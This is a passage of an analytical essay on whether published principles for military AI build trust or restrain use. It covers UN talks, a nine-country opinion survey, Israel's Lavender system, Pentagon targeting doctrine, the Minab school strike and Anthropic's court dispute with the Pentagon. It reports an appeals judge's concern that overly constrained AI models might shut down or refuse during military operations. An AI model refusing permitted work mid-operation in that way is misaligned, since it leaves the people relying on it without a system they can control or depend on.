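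China declined the 2024 text mainly because of its wording on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security. The 2026 text has no such wording, but China still opted out. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that several people at the summit said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign.

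RSIS notes that the summit's final document also does not mention a permanent dialogue, which an expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended. When a government issues only one declaration every year or two, a rival has little way to know whether its aims have changed since. Patell and Guest argue that regular contact can help with this, although an insincere government can give private assurances as easily as a sincere one.

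The UN offers a wider forum, and many states prefer it. Afina reports that participants at the 2025 regional consultations on military AI asked for structured, neutral channels to both governments and companies, and said mistrust could grow without them. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. According to Klare, Russia opposed both, and the United States also opposed the second when it came before the Assembly's disarmament committee.

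Under the 2025 resolution, the UN held its first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reserved the opening session for establishing a shared baseline. The United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and participants reached no consensus beyond broad agreement that more talks would be useful. UNODA was to send a factual summary to the disarmament committee.

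The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the exchanges could grow into a single forum that brings the scattered initiatives together, but says the great powers' reluctance will probably make this difficult. By early November 2026 the UN had adopted a Dutch and South Korean resolution for the third year running, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. These meetings let officials ask what another state's principles mean in practice, but give no one the right to check the answer.

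### Allies need test results

Allies have less reason to mislead each other, so they can learn something even from statements they can't verify. If Britain tells Australia that a program performs badly in snow, Australia can normally believe it, because Britain would also suffer if a joint operation went wrong. They can also share secret test results and watch each other's systems in exercises. Published principles mainly give allies common terms for requesting details.

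Allies in a joint operation need to share more than terms. Suppose two allies' programs each give the lorry in the farming district a confidence score of 87%. In tests, 87% of the vehicles with that score from the first program were launchers, compared with 60% from the second. If each ally sends a commander 40 vehicles flagged with that score, about 35 of the first ally's will be launchers, but only 24 of the second's. Both allies may have sincerely promised "reliable" AI, but the commander needs the test results and has to know whether the tests took place in similar countryside.

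NATO has long used common standards for equipment such as ammunition, so that one member's forces can use another's supplies. In 2022 it set up a Data and AI Review Board to help members apply its AI principles. One of the board's first tasks was to develop a certification standard. A shared standard could require every member to measure confidence scores the same way. Members would also have to agree on when a software update makes the old measurements invalid.

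Joint trials provide stronger evidence than documents. In April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States jointly operated a mixed group of uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles in England. They exchanged AI models and retrained some in flight, according to Britain's Ministry of Defence. Engineers who run a partner's model on their own aircraft learn things about it that they could not learn from a statement of principles.

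Endorsing the same declaration is a poor measure of this kind of trust. Of NATO's 32 members, 24 appear on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's list of endorsers. The other eight are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Yet the alliance's mutual defence commitment binds all 32, and NATO's AI principles apply across the alliance.

### What people in nine countries accept

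The best recent evidence on public opinion comes from a survey that Ipsos carried out in January 2026. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the answers of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The researchers registered their plan before collecting the data. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

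| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommend safe evacuation routes | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identify potential targets for future air strikes | Suggest attack options during combat | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

People in all nine countries preferred the non-lethal uses. Among the lethal ones, support fell as automation increased, and the system that destroys enemy units by itself came last everywhere. Its average score fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) Every other use, including identifying targets for air strikes, scored above the midpoint in every country.

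Jungherr and colleagues then examined which attitudes were associated with overall support for the six uses. People who rated the benefits of AI for society one point higher were, on average, 0.45 points more supportive of military AI. Those who scored one point higher on willingness to use military force were 0.17 points more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support, but it was associated with lower support for the autonomous lethal system.

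People who saw greater *risks* in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Support was 0.10 points higher for each additional point of perceived risk, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Some respondents may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its enemies will have it. Others may regard AI as important for both its benefits and its risks. The survey data can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers questioned people at only one point in time and didn't test how new information affected their views. The survey also didn't cover Ukraine, Russia, Israel or India.

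These results are weaker evidence about trust than they might seem, because respondents judged whether a use was appropriate, not whether they believed their government's promises about it. The question on air strikes also did not mention how closely people check the targets. Someone who imagined six minutes of checking might answer differently after learning that analysts had 36 seconds.

### Experiments on disclosure and oversight

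Testing whether disclosure changes opinions requires giving different people different information, and existing experiments have done this only for related questions. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (Horowitz 2016) found that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to use such weapons if this would protect American troops. Opinion therefore depends on the circumstances people have in mind, but the study did not test the effect of a government publishing its rules.

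In the West Point experiment, being told that an AI adviser had been extensively tested made cadets more willing to change their answers but made little difference to civilians. This suggests that ministries may not reassure the public much by announcing that they test their systems. However, the experiment measured whether people followed advice in a game, not whether they trusted an army.

Evidence from outside defence is not very encouraging either. For *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) ran similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had weak and sometimes negative effects on trust in both countries, and the negative effect was stronger in South Korea. One possible explanation is that people who learn more about how a government works find more to object to.

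None of these experiments tested published principles for military AI. Jungherr and colleagues call for experiments that describe different levels of human oversight, and researchers could test disclosure the same way. They could show one group nothing, a second a ministry's principles, and a third the principles with an inspector's report on how long analysts spent on each target. With 1,000 people in each group, they could probably detect a difference of about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

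The test should include a favorable and an unfavorable version of the inspector's report. If both raised trust equally, readers would be responding to the appearance of openness and not to what the inspector found. If only the favorable version raised trust, disclosure would be helping people decide when to trust their armed forces. Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch want information that helps with that decision, and the group asks states to reveal what role AI plays in their use of force and how it affects civilians. Few ministries include this when they publish their principles.

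## Whether published commitments restrain use

A published commitment can restrain even a government that nobody trusts, as long as someone can use the text to stop an official, delay a project or punish a breach. It can also make a use of military AI that was going ahead anyway look more respectable.

### Three degrees of restraint

A published commitment restrains an army most when it leads the army to drop a use it would otherwise have gone ahead with. A commitment can also delay a use or attach conditions to it, such as a test or a second reviewer. In the weakest form of restraint, the use goes ahead, but a breach can now lead to discipline, a lost contract or hard questions in parliament.

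| Degree | Example from the farming district | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The army gives up a plan to connect the lorry software to a missile battery | A file in which officials reject the plan and cite the commitment |
| Delay or conditions | The software waits six months for tests, or may flag only parked vehicles | Dates and changed requirements in the approval papers |
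| A costlier breach | The army disciplines an officer who skipped the check | A penalty for conduct that had no consequences before the commitment |

All of this evidence depends on a comparison with what the army would have done without the commitment. If the army always meant to have a commander approve each strike, its promise changes nothing today, though it may make that step harder to drop later.

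Secrecy hides the cases where a commitment restrained use more than the cases where it failed. A failed safeguard may leave visible damage and witnesses, but one that works usually leaves only a classified memo. Suppose a ministry rejects 10 of 50 proposed AI tools because of its principles, and two of the 40 it approves later cause mistakes that reach the newspapers. Outsiders see two failures and no successes, just as they would if the ministry had considered only 40 tools and approved them all. A lack of visible successes is therefore weak evidence that commitments fail, but it also means that outsiders cannot check a ministry's claim that they work.

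### Israel's account of its targeting software

The Israel Defense Forces described an AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", on their website in November 2023. They said it produced targets quickly by making recommendations to an analyst, and that the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification.

In April 2024, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) answered questions from *The Guardian* about its Lavender system in Gaza. The IDF said it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

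Six intelligence officers gave a very different account to the journalist Yuval Abraham for his investigation in *+972 Magazine*. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, they said, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% were correct and approved sweeping use of the lists. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake.

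The two sides agree that software helped compile information on individuals and that a person had to approve each target. They disagree on whether analysts treated the output as a list of targets and on how carefully they checked it. The officers described reviews of about 20 seconds, which Kahn and colleagues think was probably wrong. To settle this, outsiders would need the text of the directives and records of how long each review took.

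If the officers are right, the test restrained the army a little by delaying full use of the lists by about two weeks. But by their account, commanders then treated the result as a reason to drop another safeguard, a thorough check of each name by analysts. If the IDF are right, their directives placed a real condition on every attack. A penalty for rushed reviews is unlikely in either case, since the IDF deny that analysts skipped the independent check.

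### American assurances and an unpublished doctrine

Senior American officials gave assurances in 2026 similar to Admiral Cooper's promise about final decisions. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that when Senator Jacky Rosen questioned Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, he replied, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and said that "AI is not making lethal decisions." Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Jeff Schogol of Task & Purpose, a military news site, that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI but that the US military is not doing so.

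*USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises a June Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had revised its doctrine on joint targeting. The Pentagon approved the new text in April but did not publish it. Under the existing rules, a human operator initiates each action, whereas the revised doctrine envisages systems in which AI could start some steps of the targeting process under human supervision. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision took several years of work and drew on lessons from military operations. Another official said the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

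The doctrine doesn't contradict the public statements. In the farming district, the software might flag the lorry, send a second drone to look at it and order a casualty estimate before any analyst had accepted the flag. The commander would still make the final decision, so Cooper's promise would hold. So would the official's assurance to Bloomberg, because the software would not both select and strike the target by itself. But the analyst would now be on the loop for steps that used to need a person's approval, and would find it harder to reject a file that the software had already filled.

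None of the published pledges clearly barred this change. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, and the five American principles do not specify who must start each step. Hegseth's statement describes current practice but does not commit the Pentagon to keeping it. SecurityWeek reports that Admiral Bradley, who oversees US special operations forces, can see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit. Bradley said people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

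The evidence for the revision is limited, because it comes from journalists' accounts of an internal document. If the Pentagon published the unclassified parts, outsiders could see which steps AI may start and what the supervisor must do.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, a missile strike destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 160 people, most of them children. *The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. They had reportedly relied on old intelligence that still showed the building as part of a neighbouring naval base.

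American forces were certainly using AI in the campaign. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US Central Command said it was using a range of AI tools to manage large amounts of data quickly. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the command used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". These reports are far from showing that AI caused the deaths in Minab.

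| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A missile strike destroyed the school | Established |
| American forces struck it because of outdated intelligence | Reported finding of a preliminary US inquiry |
| American forces used AI to process data during the campaign | Confirmed by Central Command |
| They used Claude to help identify targets | Reported by *The Wall Street Journal* |
| AI selected the school, or kept people from noticing that the data were old | Suspected by critics, but not established |
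| AI makes lethal decisions for the US military | Denied by Hegseth in general terms |

The critics' main concern is speed. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they raised this at a hearing in Washington on 16 September, warning that AI may move faster than people can authenticate targets. Bloomberg's figures show that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or one every 86 seconds.

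That pace does not prove that the checks were rushed, because many people can review targets at once, and staff can prepare targets long before a war. Thirteen analysts could review all 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift, spending six minutes on each. A six-minute review should catch a mistake like the one reported if the analyst asks how old the information is and can get a recent image of the building.

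Cooper's promise about final decisions did not address this problem, since a commander can personally approve a strike on a school that the file describes as a barracks. The NSM-25 framework's rule on estimates of civilian harm was more relevant, and it was still in force on the day of the strike. If software produced the estimate for Minab, investigators could ask for the software's test records and the name of the responsible person, but the rule did not apply if people produced the estimate without AI. The public does not know which happened, so the case cannot show whether the framework failed or was irrelevant.

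### The two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon left a much better public record, because two courts examined it. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

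The Pentagon did not object to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

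Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February 2026. According to an undisputed account, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger national security systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because compelling Anthropic to provide Claude implied that it was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

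Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memorandum justifying it. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

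### Whether existing law was safeguard enough

Michael objected in the memorandum that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". On this view, Congress and the president decide what the armed forces may do, commanders apply those rules, and a company that dislikes the result can decline the business. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. Thayer argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

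Michael also made a practical argument, saying in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under missile attack could hardly wait for a company to answer the phone. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy, but whoever proposed it, a limit that depends on a phone call in an emergency is badly designed.

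On surveillance, Anthropic answered that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An official might lawfully read one person's public posts, for example, but AI could read everyone's and combine them with other records to build a profile of each person. On weapons, the company said Claude was not reliable enough. It based this on its knowledge of how its models fail, and did not ask to judge how the Pentagon conducts operations.

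Existing policy offered limited protection on weapons, since Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous ones. The Defense Department, as the customer, could also rewrite the directive after signing a contract with a supplier. The government can fairly reply that a supplier can also change its terms, and that voters cannot remove its executives.

Anthropic's limits were weaker in practice than either side suggested. They were purely contractual, and the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the terms by technical means, so it might never have learned of a breach. The limits also did not restrict decision support, so the reported use of Claude to identify targets in Iran would have complied if people decided on the strikes.

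### What the two courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most points. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an online report, quotes the majority and the dissent at length.

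| Question | District court, August | Appeals court, September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | Section 3252, which dates from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What risk does it cover? | An adversary who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the Pentagon was running it | Yes, through the training of each new version |
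| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish a critic of the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Did the Pentagon act lawfully? | No | Yes |

Lin and the appeals court disagreed less about the facts than it appears. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon could test each new model before using it. The appeals court was concerned with future versions, since the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously what he called the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during operations.

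The courts differed more sharply on free speech. Lin said that neither Hegseth's public attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" nor the continuing contract talks suggested a genuine fear of sabotage. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond before acting. The appeals court agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but held that it had not caused the exclusion. It also accepted that the matter was urgent enough for the Pentagon to hear the company's objections afterwards.

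Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as covering deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

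Both rulings can stand because they rest on different laws. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

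Neither court had to decide whether existing law adequately safeguards against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Even Lin, who ruled against the government, wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. A supplier's limit can therefore restrain the military only while it wants or needs that supplier's product.

The Pentagon soon had alternatives. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), on 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". But Olson writes that US forces used Claude in Iran within hours of Trump's order to stop, because it was so deeply embedded in their systems that removing it would take months. Even a president's order could not quickly end this use of AI, which suggests that a prohibition introduced after a system is embedded might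 have limited effect.

Nobody has shown that Anthropic's limits prevented a particular use. They may have delayed one, but only if the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons before it could turn to other suppliers. The clearest harm was to Anthropic, which says the designation lost it billions of dollars in business. The government also faced consequences for acting against Anthropic, though not for breaking a published principle. It lost one of the two cases, and the litigation exposed its internal reasoning.

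### The case that commitments restrain

Commitments can have an effect even if a ministry never punishes itself for breaking them. The political scientist Beth Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that human rights treaties work mainly through people inside a country, who use them to shape the political agenda, bring lawsuits and organise protests. Principles on military AI are weaker than treaties, but people inside and around a defence ministry can use them in much the same way.

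A military lawyer who doubts the casualty estimate for the lorry can object more effectively by citing a written rule on testing than by voicing a personal misgiving. A tester can refuse to certify the software until someone defines "reliable". Legislators can turn a ministry's own words into law, as the Senate committee tried to do when it put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its 2027 defence bill. In *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using AI to plan missions and targets "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum".

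Suppliers and their staff can also object. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, and from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

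Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board offers indirect evidence that some rules slow the military down, because officials would have little reason to waive requirements that had no effect. Abou-Elias and Hartung, writing in The Nation (2026), predict that the rush to discard rules will almost certainly lead to flawed weapons and less accountability. Their criticism also assumes that the rules had an effect, in this case a beneficial one.

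### The case that they mainly legitimise use

In *The Legitimation of Violence* (1994), the human rights lawyers Chris Jochnick and Roger Normand argued that the laws of war had done more to enable violence than to restrain it. In their view, states had written the laws loosely enough to allow the attacks their armed forces considered necessary, and the laws then made those attacks seem legitimate.

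The same argument applies more strongly to AI principles, which usually have vaguer terms and no court to interpret them. An army can truthfully announce that a human reviewed every strike, which may reassure people who would have objected had they known each review took 36 seconds. According to the Israeli officers, reassurance had the same effect inside the army early in Lavender's history, when a favourable test result made it easier to stop checking.

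Hegseth's January strategy can also support the view that published commitments do little to restrain use. He left the Pentagon's five ethical principles out of it, perhaps because they did not constrain him. Trump's repeal of the NSM-25 list showed how easily a government can withdraw a commitment that starts to constrain it. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025 and was among the Pentagon's eight suppliers a year later. Project Maven had continued with other companies after Google withdrew from it.

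Defenders of commitments can reasonably argue that publishing them makes it possible to oppose their withdrawal. Because the NSM-25 list was public, the privacy group EPIC could identify what the White House had removed, and Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, could urge Congress to write the main safeguards into law. Publication made the repeal slightly harder politically, but did not stop it.

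Defenders of vague principles can point out that they give officials a reason to write specific rules, as Britain did when it issued JSP 936 to put its five principles into practice. Critics can reply that officials may choose not to write such rules, and that outsiders rarely learn whether anyone follows them. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, argues that minimal transparency has insulated military AI from meaningful scrutiny by the public and legislators. Its count of at least $75 billion for AI-driven programmes since 2016 leaves out secret ones, and legislators cannot invoke a principle against a system they don't know exists.

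The dispute over Anthropic raises a further difficulty, because people who invoke a limit need some protection from retaliation. Henderson warned in her dissent that a replacement supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving other contractors uncertain. Katsas answers that the law concerns what a supplier can do to a military system, and that good intentions do not remove the danger. Even if he is right, a supplier now has a strong reason not to voice objections.

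The repeal of the NSM-25 framework gives inspectors an unusual chance to check both views. They could compare how American forces tested software for estimating civilian harm in the six months before and after 5 June 2026. If officials cut back the tests once the framework had gone, and nothing else explains the change, the framework was probably restraining them. If the testing stayed the same, other rules or professional habits may have been the reason forces tested the software. If there was hardly any testing in either period, the framework had let the government claim a safeguard that its forces did not apply.
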